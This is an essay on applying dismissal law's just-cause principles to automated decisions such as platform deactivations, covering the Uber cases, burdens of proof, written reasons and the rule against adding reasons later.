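# Just Cause for AI Decisions: What Dismissal Law Teaches About Demanding Reasons

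## Just cause, employment at will and decisions made by software

Just cause is the rule that an employer may dismiss a worker only for a good reason that the employer can show. Statutes also call it a "valid reason" or a "fair reason". Most industrialised countries have some form of it, but the default in most of the United States is employment at will, under which either side may end the job for any reason the law does not forbid, or for none. Both rules developed around decisions made by human supervisors. Employers, platforms and public bodies now also use software to choose whom to dismiss, suspend or exclude. Much like dismissed workers, the people affected want to know what they did wrong, and they want someone to prove it.

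### The driver's case

Four Uber drivers took a dispute of this kind to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on 4 April 2023. Uber had sent each of them a message saying that it had deactivated their account for fraud. Deactivation is the removal or long suspension of a worker's access to a platform such as a ride or delivery app. Three of the four messages gave no details of the breach, according to *Uber judgment*, a case summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the drivers were told only that they had broken Uber's terms by committing fraud. Uber called the decision final. Uber said that a program named ERAF had first checked for several kinds of fraud against dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team had then taken the final step.

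Any of those three people would probably agree that fraud is a good reason to end a driver's access to a platform. But the word "fraud" names a category of conduct, not a specific event. Unless the platform identifies a date, a trip or an act, the driver can only deny ever having committed fraud.

If the driver were an American employee at will, they could demand almost nothing. Most US employers can legally fire a worker without warning, explanation or severance pay, according to *‘Just Cause’ Job Protections* from PERI, a University of Massachusetts research institute that recommends just-cause laws. Uber's one-line message would be more than the law required. The driver could sue only by arguing that the real reason was illegal, such as race or age. Most American platform workers are even worse off, because the companies class them as independent contractors, and most employment protections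 don't cover contractors.

Under a just cause standard, the same driver could make Uber identify the conduct it objected to, produce the trip records and defend its decision to someone who does not work for Uber. If Uber could not justify the decision, the driver could ask for the account back and for the lost earnings.

### Where each rule applies

Employment at will is symmetrical on paper, since the worker may also quit at any time and for any reason. The freedom to quit was once a real gain, because workers in early England could face fines or prison for leaving without permission. Horace Gay Wood's 1877 treatise on master and servant helped to establish the American version of the rule. Seiner illustrates the rule's breadth in *Sensible Just Cause*, a law review article, by noting that nothing prevents an employer from firing someone for having an astrological sign the employer disapproves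 of.

Congress has since made exceptions to the rule. Employers with fifteen or more workers may not dismiss people because of their race, colour, sex, religion or national origin. Other federal statutes protect workers aged forty and over, workers with disabilities, people who organise with colleagues, and people who take certain family or medical leave. States and cities have added more protections. But these laws forbid only particular reasons, whereas just cause requires the employer to give a good one. The employer who relies on astrology breaks none of these laws but lacks just cause. The same would be true of a platform whose model closed accounts because of a meaningless correlation in its data. An audit for discrimination might find nothing wrong with that model.

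Some workers in the United States do have just-cause protection. Arbitrators have applied the standard for decades under union contracts, though by 2019 only 10.3% of the workforce belonged to a union. Many career public employees have similar protection under civil service law, but it varies widely by government and type of job. Montana has a statute for private employers. New York City adopted a just-cause law for fast-food workers, and Philadelphia adopted one for parking lot workers. PERI reports that New York has since extended its protections to app-based ride-hail and delivery workers, building on more modest rules in Seattle and Washington State.

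Just cause does not guarantee a job for life. Seiner, who wants it for all American workers, would still allow a one-year probationary period and dismissals in an economic downturn.

### The five demands

Stripped of local detail, just cause makes five demands of an employer. In the driver's case they come out like this:

1. A reason. Uber must have a ground for closing the account that is good enough to justify closing it.
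2. A statement of the reason. Uber must tell the driver what the ground is, in enough detail for the driver to answer it.
3. Proof. Uber must have evidence that the driver did what it alleges, and in most just-cause systems Uber loses if the evidence leaves the matter open.
4. Outside review. Someone independent of Uber, such as an arbitrator, a tribunal or a court, must be able to look at the reason and the proof.
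5. A remedy. If the decision does not stand up, the driver must get something back: the account, money, or both.

The provisions PERI recommends to legislators are similar to this list. They include a good performance-based reason that the employer must prove, enforcement in court, and reinstatement, damages and penalties. PERI also wants employers to give advance notice of performance problems and a chance to correct them, which many arbitrators would treat as part of having a good reason.

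The demands depend on one another. Uber had the right kind of reason and stated it, though barely, but it offered the driver no evidence and no way to appeal. A reason given without these is of little use to the person who receives it. An appeal is also of little use without outside review. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a study of American platform work, reports that workers usually appeal through the app or by email to call centre staff who have little authority to overturn anything.

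### Which decisions count, and who makes them

A consequential AI decision is one in which software output about a person determines, or heavily influences, whether they get or keep something they depend on, such as a job, an account, a loan, a benefit or a home. The drivers relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a comparable threshold. It covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or significantly affect them in some other way. The Amsterdam court found both kinds of effect in the drivers' case, because Uber had ended their contracts and they could no longer work through the app.

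A temporary decision can also meet the threshold. The Dutch data protection authority has treated temporary suspensions as significant because a blocked driver earns nothing in the meantime. The software doesn't have to be sophisticated either. ERAF, with its dozens of rules, may be very different from a modern learned model, but Human Rights Watch notes that AI has no agreed definition and that people use the term for both rule-based and learning systems. The distinction makes no difference to the driver on the day the account closes, but it matters a great deal later, when someone tries to find out why the account was closed.

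What does change the driver's position from the start is how the work is split between software and people. There are three common arrangements.

Sometimes software makes the decision and no person reviews it before it takes effect. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for this. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently cut off drivers whose ratings stayed low. French regulator CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a complete absence of human intervention. Uber disputes this and has appealed. In Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), a spokesperson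 said the company's policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions.

Uber said that its software recommended closing an account and a person signed off. The court rejected this description and treated the decisions as wholly automated, because the staff reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the judgment's words as quoted by Fountain Court, a set of London barristers. A lower court had ruled the other way. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court found no example of the risk team talking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding based on the conversation. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing that account. An interview is fairly weak evidence of independent judgment, since a person can hold one and still follow the software's flag, but it does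 at least bring in information the software did not already have.

Sometimes a manager makes the decision using evidence that software has recorded or calculated. Carter (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, describes a product called Enaible that gives remote workers a productivity score, and a system at the insurer MetLife that tracks employees' conversations with customers. Employers can use such data in decisions that line managers would ordinarily make, such as those on pay and the allocation of work. Where just cause applies, ordinary dismissal law already covers a manager's decision to dismiss someone over a low productivity score, but it may not be possible to test the score.

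These arrangements overlap. If a manager dismisses everyone below a certain score, the score is no longer just evidence but determines the outcome. This is a problem for any law that depends on whether a decision was fully automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings, objects that the court limited the drivers' right to information to fully automated decisions, because people need an explanation just as much when a person formally decides but an algorithm plays the crucial supporting part. Just cause avoids the problem because the duty attaches to the dismissal. The decision maker, meaning the employer, platform or public body that answers for the decision, owes a good reason whether a person or a program produced it.

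### Explanation and justification

Suppose Uber had written to the driver, "Your fraud score was 41, and we close accounts that score above 40." That would be an explanation, an account of how or why a decision came about, and it might be complete and accurate.

Suppose Uber had instead written, "On six evenings in March you accepted trips, did not drive them and collected the cancellation fee. Our terms forbid that. You had two warnings, so exclusion fits the breach." This is a justification because it gives reasons that show the decision was acceptable under a standard that binds the decision maker. It contains an alleged fact, a rule and a judgment that the penalty is proportionate, and the driver can dispute each separately. Someone else may have been using the account in March, the terms may allow a driver to cancel when the passenger does not turn up, or the two warnings may have gone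 to an old email address. The driver can do little against "41" except ask what went into it.

The Amsterdam court held that the information must include the factors in the decision and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", not just a number. In one of the linked rulings, it added that the information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons. Metikoš sensibly connects this to the right to challenge a decision. Explanation is valuable as a means to that end, because people cannot contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. But a driver who received a perfect list of weighted factors might still not know which trips Uber considered fraudulent, and would not be told why those factors should justify taking away anyone's living.

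A justification can also be sound even though it played no part in the decision. Employment lawyers call a false reason of this kind a pretext. An employer who only had to justify a dismissal could offer a pretext, so a just-cause duty must also require some explanation of how the decision was made, at least to check that the stated reason actually led to it.

### Why compare with dismissal

Dismissal law is a useful model because it developed around a relationship with the same problems, including unequal power. Employment at will lets either side end the relationship freely, but a driver who leaves costs Uber almost nothing, while Uber can end most of a driver's income with a message. Human Rights Watch found that platforms have almost unlimited discretion over whom they deactivate, why and for how long.

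The company also holds nearly all the information, including the trip logs, the fraud rules and the score. Uber argued in Amsterdam that it could refuse the drivers' requests because the details were trade secrets, and disclosing them would help cheats evade its checks and competitors copy them. The worry about cheats has some basis, since a fraud rule is easier to evade once everyone can read it. But the court found that Uber had not shown why these concerns required it to withhold everything.

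Losing access to a platform can also do serious harm. The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025) describes Steve McDougall of Gloucester, Massachusetts, who earned about $900 a week delivering for Uber Eats and DoorDash by e-bike while looking after a teenage daughter and two disabled parents. When Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023, 44 could not have covered a $400 emergency. Forty had lost access to a platform at least once, and most of them said they received no explanation or an inadequate one. Nearly half of the forty said the platform eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from fewer than twenty people in a sample that does not represent platform workers generally. Still, the platforms reversed these decisions themselves,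 by their own standards, after the workers had already lost the income.

Governments have begun to draw the comparison too. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193, which calls for formal review when an automated system deactivates a worker, whether or not the worker is an employee. Eurofound, an EU agency, points out that the convention binds only the states that ratify it.

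The comparison could still fail, and it looks weakest in three places. The first is scale. A supervisor dismisses people one at a time and can usually remember the case, but one badly set threshold repeats its error on every account it is applied to. Giving every affected person a hearing may be the wrong remedy or too expensive.

Statistical reasons are a deeper problem. The drivers in the Amsterdam litigation also asked how the company calculated their fraud probability scores. Such a score measures how often similar accounts turn out to be fraudulent. Just cause depends on what the individual driver did, and it is not obvious that even a very high probability can establish that.

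Finally, the explanation may be wrong about what produced the model's output. An engineer can look up which rule fired in a system of written rules, but the explanation for a learned model's output often comes from a separate procedure or from text the model itself generates, and it can be fluent and plausible but wrong. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produced the output its faithfulness. Employers also give false reasons, and tribunals catch some of them by questioning the manager and reading the emails. A tribunal has no comparable emails to read for a model, and questioning the model may only produce more text of doubtful accuracy.

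## Choosing which decisions need a reason and who must prove it

A tribunal can question a manager or read emails only if the worker qualifies for its protection. Many workers do not qualify, and the newest are usually excluded.

### Who qualifies

In Great Britain, employees whose jobs end before 1 January 2027 need two years' service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. Those whose jobs end on or after that date will need six months, according to the government's guidance page *Unfair dismissal rights*. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Employment Rights Act 2025* says more than six million employees will gain protection. Ministers originally proposed protection from the first day of work. Defeats in the House of Lords forced them to settle for six months, according to another of the firm's briefings, *Employment Rights Act*.

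The original plan also included an "initial period" in which employers would have faced a lighter test for dismissing someone. The final Act leaves it out (Morgan Lewis, *Groundbreaking legal reforms passed with important last minute amendments*, 2026). That seems a pity, because a lighter duty towards newcomers is a reasonable compromise between a full duty and none. Anyone drafting a rule for AI decisions could still use the idea.

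Montana is the only American state that does not follow employment at will, according to Baker Donelson's *Montana LE Easy Guide*, but it allows a probationary period. If the employer doesn't set one, the default is twelve months. During probation, the job is at will, under Montana Code Annotated's *Elements of wrongful discharge* (2023). Employers also keep "the broadest discretion" over managers and supervisors, however long they have served.

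The main international treaty on dismissal, the ILO's *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982*, usually known as Convention 158, permits exceptions of this kind. States may exclude casual workers, workers on fixed-term contracts and workers on probation, provided the employer sets the probation period in advance and keeps it to a reasonable length. They may also exclude workers because of the firm's size, but they must first consult employers' and workers' organisations where these exist, and must report the exclusion and give their reasons. British tribunals consider an employer's size and administrative resources later, when deciding whether it acted reasonably, so they can expect less paperwork from a small employer than from a large one.

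A trial period makes some sense for a ride-hailing app, because the platform knows little about a new driver and people who open accounts to cheat will mostly use new ones. But length of service is not a useful threshold for mortgage applications, since nearly every applicant is new to the lender. A better threshold there is how much the person stands to lose, which is roughly how the GDPR's test of significant effects works.

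Thresholds based on time also tempt decision makers to end contracts or accounts before they reach the threshold. Convention 158 requires safeguards against employers using fixed-term contracts to avoid the duty, and British law treats it as a dismissal when such a contract expires without being renewed. A platform could avoid the duty in the same way by issuing accounts that expire after five months, so a rule for platforms should treat a refusal to renew an account as a decision to close it.

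### What it means to carry the burden

Suppose Uber closes a driver's account, alleging that the driver dishonestly collected cancellation fees on six evenings, and the driver replies that someone else was using the account. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. If the tribunal cannot tell who was using the account, the driver gets it back when Uber has the burden, but it stays closed when the driver does.

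A lesser burden is to produce evidence. A party with only this burden must offer enough evidence to make the question worth deciding, and then it is the other side's turn to answer. Uber could probably meet it by handing over the trip logs, without having to persuade anyone that the driver was the person behind the wheel.

The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden of proof, sets how convincing the evidence must be. In employment disputes it is usually "more likely than not", which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. Under that standard, the burden of proof decides only ties. These include cases in which both sides have equally strong evidence, but also cases in which nobody kept any records or the only record is a score that nobody can interpret.

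Suppose a platform has closed a hundred drivers' accounts, and the surviving evidence in each case makes fraud exactly as likely as not. If the platform must prove fraud, all hundred accounts reopen and about fifty cheats come back. If the drivers must prove their innocence, all hundred stay closed and about fifty honest people lose their work. Both rules produce about fifty mistakes, so the burden of proof only determines who suffers from them, although it may also give the party who carries it a motive to collect better evidence next time.

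### How dismissal laws divide it

Convention 158 requires a valid reason for dismissal, connected with the worker's capacity or conduct or with the needs of the business. Its Article 9 is meant to ensure that the worker does not have to "bear alone the burden" of proving that the dismissal was unjustified. States can achieve this by placing the burden on the employer, by letting the tribunal decide the reason from both sides' evidence, or by doing both. The second option on its own doesn't settle what should happen when neither side has evidence.

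American labour arbitrators generally require the employer to prove just cause when a union challenges a dismissal, and New York City's fast-food law does the same.

In Britain, section 98 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* requires the employer to show its main reason for the dismissal and that the reason is of an acceptable kind: capability, conduct, redundancy, a legal bar on continuing the work, or "some other substantial reason". The tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient for dismissal, and the section doesn't assign the burden of proof on that question to either party.

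Under the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Cancer Research UK v Harding*, an employer in a misconduct case must prove that it genuinely believed in the misconduct. Neither side bears the burden of proof on whether the employer had reasonable grounds for that belief or investigated properly. Having no burden makes sense when the question is whether a penalty was reasonable on known facts, because that is a judgment, and a burden of proof is poorly suited to making judgments. It makes less sense for the investigation, since the employer knows exactly what it did and didn't look into.

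Until 1980 British employers also had to prove that they had acted reasonably. A journal article, *Individual Employment Low Aspects* (1981), predicted that removing this burden would make "virtually no change in practice", because tribunals had not decided cases very differently when earlier reforms shifted the burden. More than thirty years after the change, a judge in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Ms I M Yeung v Capstone Care Ltd* complained that it was "dispiritingly common" for tribunals to go on placing the burden on the employer.

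A worker who has not served long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal has to prove the reason for the dismissal, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr P J W Ross v Eddie Stobart Ltd* (2013) illustrates. Peter Ross had driven lorries for the firm for nine and a half months, when the threshold was one year. He could not bring an ordinary claim, so he argued that the firm had dismissed him for whistleblowing, a ground that needs no minimum service. He had told a manager, correctly, that an order to attend the depot broke the rules on drivers' working time. Because he was short of the threshold, he had to prove that this was why the firm dismissed him, and he lost. Under the six-month threshold, he could have brought an ordinary claim and made the firm show its reason.

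Even so, the appeal judges did not think the burden of proof had decided the outcome. The original tribunal had heard the manager's evidence and believed that he dismissed Ross because of Ross's conduct. The judges repeated an earlier court's observation that the burden of proof decides few dismissal cases.

Workers have a heavier burden in Montana. Under the state's Wrongful Discharge from Employment Act, the absence of good cause is an element of the worker's claim, and a claimant normally has to prove each element. The Niskanen Center's *Forgotten origins Montana's just cause employment law* reports that employers lobbied for the Act in 1987 to escape expensive court rulings. That may help explain why the burden falls on the worker. Union members instead use the grievance process in their contracts, as MSU Extension Local Government Center's *What is The Montana Wrongful Discharge from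 Employment Act?* (2025) explains. A union member and a non-union worker fired for the same thing may therefore face opposite burdens of proof.

The employer does have to present evidence first. The Montana Supreme Court applied this rule in *K. Shepherd v. DOC* (2023). The state's Department of Corrections had dismissed its head of human resources, Kila Shepherd, who had recorded a meeting and then given investigators inconsistent accounts of it. The department had to produce evidence of good cause. Shepherd then had to point to specific facts suggesting that its reason was false, arbitrary, unrelated to the job or not the real one. She said the department was retaliating because she had reported sexual harassment, but the court found only speculation to support this and ruled against her without a trial. American courts follow a similar sequence in discrimination cases.

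The same court had applied these steps two years earlier to a programme manager at a mental health centre, in a ruling that Justia's *Buckley v. Western Community Mental Health Center* summarises. Both women were managers, and Montana gives employers extra latitude over managers, so an ordinary worker may face less difficulty than these two cases suggest.

### A lower standard that agencies rarely chose

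The US government has tried varying the standard of proof instead. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from federal employees, and its *Performance-Based Actions under Chapters 43 and 75 of Title 5* compares an agency's two routes for removing someone. For misconduct, the agency needs a preponderance of the evidence, but for poor performance it may choose a route that requires only "substantial evidence". This means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate even if other reasonable people would disagree, so an agency can meet the standard even when the board thinks the agency is probably wrong.

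Congress created the easier route in 1978 to help agencies remove poor performers. MSPB's *Addressing Poor Performers and the Law* (2009) found that agencies still used the harder route in most cases. The board concluded that the level of proof was neither the problem nor the solution. Supervisors told it that their real difficulty was setting performance standards and documenting how well employees met them.

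This is good evidence against the idea that a high standard of proof is what keeps bad workers in their jobs, but the two routes differed in more than the standard of proof. To use the easier route, an agency had to show that the employee had failed in a critical part of the job and give them a chance to improve first. Some agencies may have chosen the harder standard to avoid those steps, and a few told the board that the easier route had too many technicalities.

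A later ruling separates the standard for making a decision from the standard for reviewing it. Under the Department of Veterans Affairs' own disciplinary statute, the board was to uphold decisions supported by substantial evidence. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the department must still find misconduct more likely than not before it disciplines anyone, according to *Undoing the Last Four Years*, a summary by the training company FELTG. The distinction also applies to software. A platform that closes every account with a 30% probability of fraud is not finding fraud more likely than not, even if a lenient reviewer would uphold the closures.

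### Why the decision maker should carry it

Much of the argument concerns who holds the evidence. Robinson (1996), in *Judicial Interpretation of the WDEA*, a review of Montana's first decade under the Act, observes that dismissed workers need documents and witnesses that only the employer has. He suggests this may be one reason disputes under the Act seldom go to arbitration, where workers have little power to demand such material. A deactivated driver similarly depends on evidence held by the platform.

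A right to demand documents would help, but the driver would have to know which ones to ask for. Placing the burden of proof on the platform also makes disputes about trade secrets somewhat less contentious. A platform can keep its fraud rules confidential if it accepts that it may lose cases it could have won by disclosing them.

The decision maker also chose whether and when to act. It could have collected more evidence before closing the account, while the driver starts collecting evidence only after the message arrives, perhaps months after the trips in question.

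People often add that it is hard to prove a negative. It is hard for a driver accused only of "fraud", but much easier for one who must show that they did not cancel a particular trip on 9 March. The difficulty is therefore partly an argument for making the platform state its reason precisely, which would help the driver whoever has the burden of proof.

One objection is that all this protects the guilty as well as the innocent. A driver who cheats benefits from missing records as much as an honest one does, and passengers and colleagues suffer as a result. Keeping better records also costs money. These drawbacks are real, but experience with dismissal suggests that they are smaller than employers fear. If the burden of proof decides few cases, few guilty workers can be escaping because of it.

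That reassurance may not hold for AI. The British tribunals that rarely needed the burden of proof could hear from managers and decide whether to believe them. If software closed the account and nobody can say why, more cases will probably end undecided, and the burden will matter more than it did for Peter Ross. That increases the drawbacks of placing the burden on the platform as well as those of leaving it with the driver.

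### Moving the burden in AI decisions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the burden of proof for AI decisions is already split between two groups. Developers and the organisations that use a model must show from its overall track record that it is reliable. But a person who contests a single decision has to find the error in it. If the model is 95% accurate, that person must argue that their case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

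Suppose a platform's model flags 10,000 drivers' accounts and is right about 9,500 of them. The platform has met its burden of proving that the model works. The 500 drivers it wrongly flagged are all told that the system works, and each must find out alone what went wrong.

Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, a mortgage applicant whom a bank's automated system refuses because her debts are too high for her income. The debt-to-income figure may be wrong because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or old data, but she has no easy way to know. They suggest that the bank check its data with her. If the bank had to prove the figure whenever she disputed it, it would have a good reason to check before refusing her.

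They deliberately consider only decisions made without a human. They note that when a human makes the decision with the help of a model's recommendation, the affected person must also work out how the decision-maker used it. Adding a human reviewer can therefore make the affected person's task harder, which is another reason to leave the burden of proof with the organisation that employs the reviewer.

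Moving the burden of proof achieves nothing if the decision maker can meet it by citing the system's accuracy. The decision maker would then defeat all 500 wrongly flagged drivers with the same 95% figure. The rule works only if the decision maker has to give evidence about the individual case.

Montana's arrangement would also work badly for AI decisions. An employer has to go to some trouble to assemble evidence of good cause, but a platform can produce a log and a score in seconds. If that were enough to shift the burden to the driver, the driver would be no better off.

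A version closer to the British one looks more workable. Huang and Grote distinguish between the evidence needed to trigger a review and the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and the first can be modest. The driver might only have to dispute a specific fact, for example by saying that they were not driving on those evenings. The platform would then have to prove that fact. The reviewer would decide whether closing the account was a reasonable response, and neither side would have the burden of proof on that question. Since the platform would need to prove only what drivers dispute, it would not have to prepare a full case for every account it closes.

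### Decisions that are not like dismissal

A dismissal takes away something the worker already has, on a known date, for reasons that usually concern that worker alone. Many AI decisions lack at least one of these features.

Refusing to hire someone takes away nothing they had, and Convention 158 covers only the ending of employment by the employer. Hiring decisions are also often comparative. If 200 people apply for one job, the employer must reject 199 of them, including many who are suitable, so it can't prove that each was unsuitable. It could more realistically show that it used relevant criteria and applied them consistently. For hiring filters, Huang and Grote mention whether the model ignores race and gender and whether it performs similarly across groups, which are mostly questions about the filter as a whole. Software that rejects everyone who lacks a certain qualification is closer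 to dismissal, because each rejection depends on a finding about the applicant that can be false. The decision on Aisha's mortgage is also closer to dismissal, because the bank could grant it without refusing anyone else.

When a system ranks workers, it is hard to say when the decision happened. A dispatch system may offer a driver slightly fewer trips each week until the driver quits, without anyone closing the account. A rule could treat a large enough drop in offers as deactivation, but someone would then have to determine whether the system had demoted the driver or the month was just slow.

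Pricing is harder still. A customer has no general right to keep paying the same price, and a seller may raise it for everyone because costs or demand have gone up. If software charges one customer more because it predicts that they will pay, the reason concerns that person, and the seller could no doubt prove that the prediction was accurate. But the customer objects to being charged more for that reason, even if the prediction was accurate. Who has to prove the reason makes little difference until the law settles which reasons for charging one person more are acceptable.

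## Putting the reasons in writing before any dispute

A platform can carry the burden of proof only if everyone knows what it has to prove. Many dismissal laws therefore require employers to state their reasons in writing at the time of dismissal, and then hold them to those reasons.

### What a notice has to contain

In April 1987 a French shop dismissed the head of its meat counter with a letter that cited only "extremely serious" faults. In court, the employer produced documents showing that several packets of meat on the shelves and in the cold room were days past their sell-by date. An appeal court in Reims accepted this and rejected the worker's claims. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that ruling in *N° 88-44.308* (1990). It held that a letter without a precise reason counts as a letter without any reason, so the employer could not rely on the expired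 meat, which it had left out of the letter.

A sentence giving the date and the location of the meat would probably have been enough. In its official template, *Modèle de lettre de licenciement pour motif personnel disciplinaire* (2017), DREETS Normandie asks employers for precise, objective facts that someone else can verify, with dates, places and context if possible. The worker must also be personally responsible for those facts, so old meat in the cold room is the counter head's fault only if checking the dates was the counter head's job.

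Uber's messages about "fraud" would fail this test. A notice that passes might read: "At 19:40 on 9 March you accepted a trip, stayed where you were until the passenger gave up, and collected the cancellation fee." The driver could check that against their phone's location history, or might remember being stuck behind an accident.

Employers in Luxembourg must give reasons for a dismissal only if the worker asks. The employer then has a month to reply with "a maximum of precision", according to cdm.lu, the website of the country's chamber of trades. This rule would appeal to a platform that closes thousands of accounts, since many drivers would presumably never ask. But an employer that waits for a request writes its reasons when it already expects a dispute. A platform could avoid this problem by recording its reasons in full when it decides to close an account and sending the long version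 only on request.

### When the list of reasons closes

The rule against new reasons limits the decision maker to reasons it held when it acted. Countries differ on whether it must also have given those reasons at the time.

In France, the reasons an employer gives in the dismissal letter set the limits of the dispute, under the Labour Code provision reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L1235-2*. Judges must stay within those reasons and consider all of them. In *Pourvoi n° 22-22.206* (2024), the Cour de cassation overturned a judgment because the judges had skipped one accusation in the letter, even though the employer had not developed it in its submissions.

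Before 2017, an employer with good reasons could lose the case solely because its dismissal letter was vague, as CMS's law firm briefing *La lettre de licenciement* warned. A reform that year softened the rule. The labour ministry's guide *La rupture du contrat de travail* (2020) explains that the employer may now clarify its reasons within fifteen days of the dismissal or of a request from the worker. For example, if the letter cited repeated lateness, the employer may supply the missing dates. It may not add a new reason, or supply reasons if the letter gave none.

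Since the reform, workers who don't ask for clarification can also no longer win on vagueness alone. If the reason turns out to be sound, they get at most one month's pay for the vague letter. This seems harsh, because the employer doesn't have to mention the procedure for requesting clarification in the letter, and a worker may lose the argument by missing a fifteen-day deadline they had never heard of. The Paris lawyer Jantet-Hidalgo (2018), in *Motivation de la lettre de licenciement*, asked whether giving reasons had become a mere rule of procedure. For AI decisions, I would copy the employer's fifteen-day deadline but leave out the worker's.

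British tribunals look at what the employer knew, rather than what it wrote. In the leading case, an employer dismissed an abattoir manager for refusing to buy most of the animals directly from farmers, then discovered misconduct and tried to use it to justify the dismissal. In 1977 the House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to allow this. According to Brightmine's *Unfair dismissal*, it held that tribunals must judge fairness by the facts the employer knew, or should have known, when it decided. Without "should have known", an employer could benefit from not investigating.

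Misconduct discovered later can still reduce the manager's compensation, even though it does not make the dismissal fair. In the passage quoted in *W Devis and Sons Ltd v Atkins*, the Lords reasoned that compensation must be just and equitable, and that it may fall to nothing if "the employee has suffered no injustice by being dismissed".

An internal appeal moves the cut-off for what information counts. In *West Midlands Co-operative Society v Tipton* (1986), the House of Lords ruled that information that emerges during an internal process also counts, according to a case note on *Post Office v Crouch*. This can help either side, because an appeal may confirm a suspicion or clear the worker.

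Claims for breach of contract work differently, even in Britain. Crawford (2012) explains in *Dismissals* that an employee guilty of gross misconduct cannot get damages for wrongful dismissal, even if the employer learned of the misconduct only after the dismissal. Employment Law Worldview's *Employee gets red card in Leeds United dismissal claim* reports that Leeds United used this rule to withhold the rest of an employee's notice pay over something he had done five years earlier. A contract claim depends on whether the employer was entitled to end the contract, while an unfair dismissal claim depends on whether it behaved reasonably when it did so. Anyone drafting a rule for AI has to choose between those questions before deciding how to treat evidence found after the decision.

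German law is more generous to employers. A notice of ordinary dismissal need not include reasons, and in court the employer may rely on facts that existed when it gave notice, even if it discovered them later. The main restriction is that where staff have elected a works council, the employer must tell the council its reasons before dismissing anyone. The employer can't later rely on a ground it knew about but kept from the council, and it must consult the council again before raising a ground it discovered later. The consultation therefore limits the grounds the employer can use in court, as the dismissal letter does in France, though less strictly.

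American courts face a similar problem when an employer's original reason was illegal. A Nashville newspaper company dismissed Christine McKennon at 62, after she had worked there for some thirty years, saying it was cutting costs. She sued for age discrimination. Under questioning before the trial, she admitted copying confidential financial documents and showing them to her husband. She had feared for her job and wanted "insurance". The company then sent her a letter dismissing her a second time, and the lower courts held that the copying left her with no remedy.

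In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer cannot justify a dismissal with misconduct it discovered only afterwards, because "the employer could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have." But the justices also thought it pointless to give back a job that the company would lawfully end the next day. A worker whose misconduct is discovered after the dismissal therefore generally gets neither the job nor future pay, and lost wages normally run only until the date of discovery. To limit the remedy in this way, the employer must first prove that it would have dismissed the worker for that misconduct alone.

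### The rule for public bodies

American public agencies face a rule closer to the French one. In the US Supreme Court case *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC approved a plan under which the managers' shares, unlike everyone else's, would not convert into shares of the reorganised company. The SEC said it was only applying principles that courts had already established.

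The Court found that the courts had established no such principles. The SEC then argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the restriction. The justices accepted that the agency had broad powers to protect investors, but they would not consider this argument because the agency had not relied on its experience when it made the order. They sent the case back. The SEC reached the same result, this time giving its experience as the reason, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

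The US Supreme Court addressed how much an agency may add in a more recent case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020). In 2017 the acting homeland security secretary ended DACA, a programme that shielded people brought to the country as children from deportation, because she considered it unlawful. Nine months later her successor added policy reasons, which the Court disregarded. An agency may explain its original reasoning more fully, or it may make a new decision for new reasons and follow the required procedure, but it may not keep the old decision and attach new reasons to it. The Court said "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", so the rule applies even when the new reasons come from officials rather than their lawyers.

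### What the rule achieves and what it costs

An employer that has to write down the date and place of an offence must first check whether it knows them. French procedure allows time for this by requiring the employer to meet with the worker and then wait at least two working days before sending the dismissal letter. This presumably prevents some bad dismissals, although nobody can count how many.

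The rule also removes the motive to go looking for excuses. Employers' behavior after McKennon's case suggests that this motive is strong. Evidence found after a dismissal could now reduce what an employer owed, and according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Stop, Drop and Roll* (2004), employers began searching workers' backgrounds for anything that might have justified a dismissal. The justices had expected some of this and hoped that awards of legal fees would deter most abuse. The search would be much easier for a platform, because it has a log of every trip the driver ever made and software can compare them all with every clause of the terms in seconds. It would find at least one breach by almost anyone who has driven for five years.

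The French shop's case shows the main drawback. The shop may have had a good reason to dismiss the head of the meat counter, but it lost because its letter was badly written. The SEC took four years to reach the same decision again. In the DACA case the government complained that making a new decision first would be "an idle and useless formality", and sometimes it will be. The law review article *Chenery Unmasked* argues that the American rule is too categorical because relying on a later reason is sometimes sensible. That seems right when the later reason only fills in a missing detail, which is roughly what the French reform now allows.

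Employers also write notices defensively. If they can use only what is in the letter, it is safest to include everything, and since French judges must examine every accusation, adding a weak one does little harm. But adding the wrong complaint can void the whole dismissal. In an example from the French labour ministry, an employer accuses a worker of misconduct and also complains that they are "always on strike". Striking is a protected freedom, so the dismissal is void even if the misconduct was real.

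Software could make this much worse, because a program can list forty possible breaches as easily as one. A rule for platforms should probably require the notice to identify each ground that would have been enough on its own to close the account, and ignore the rest. New York City's fast-food law has a similar rule against new reasons.

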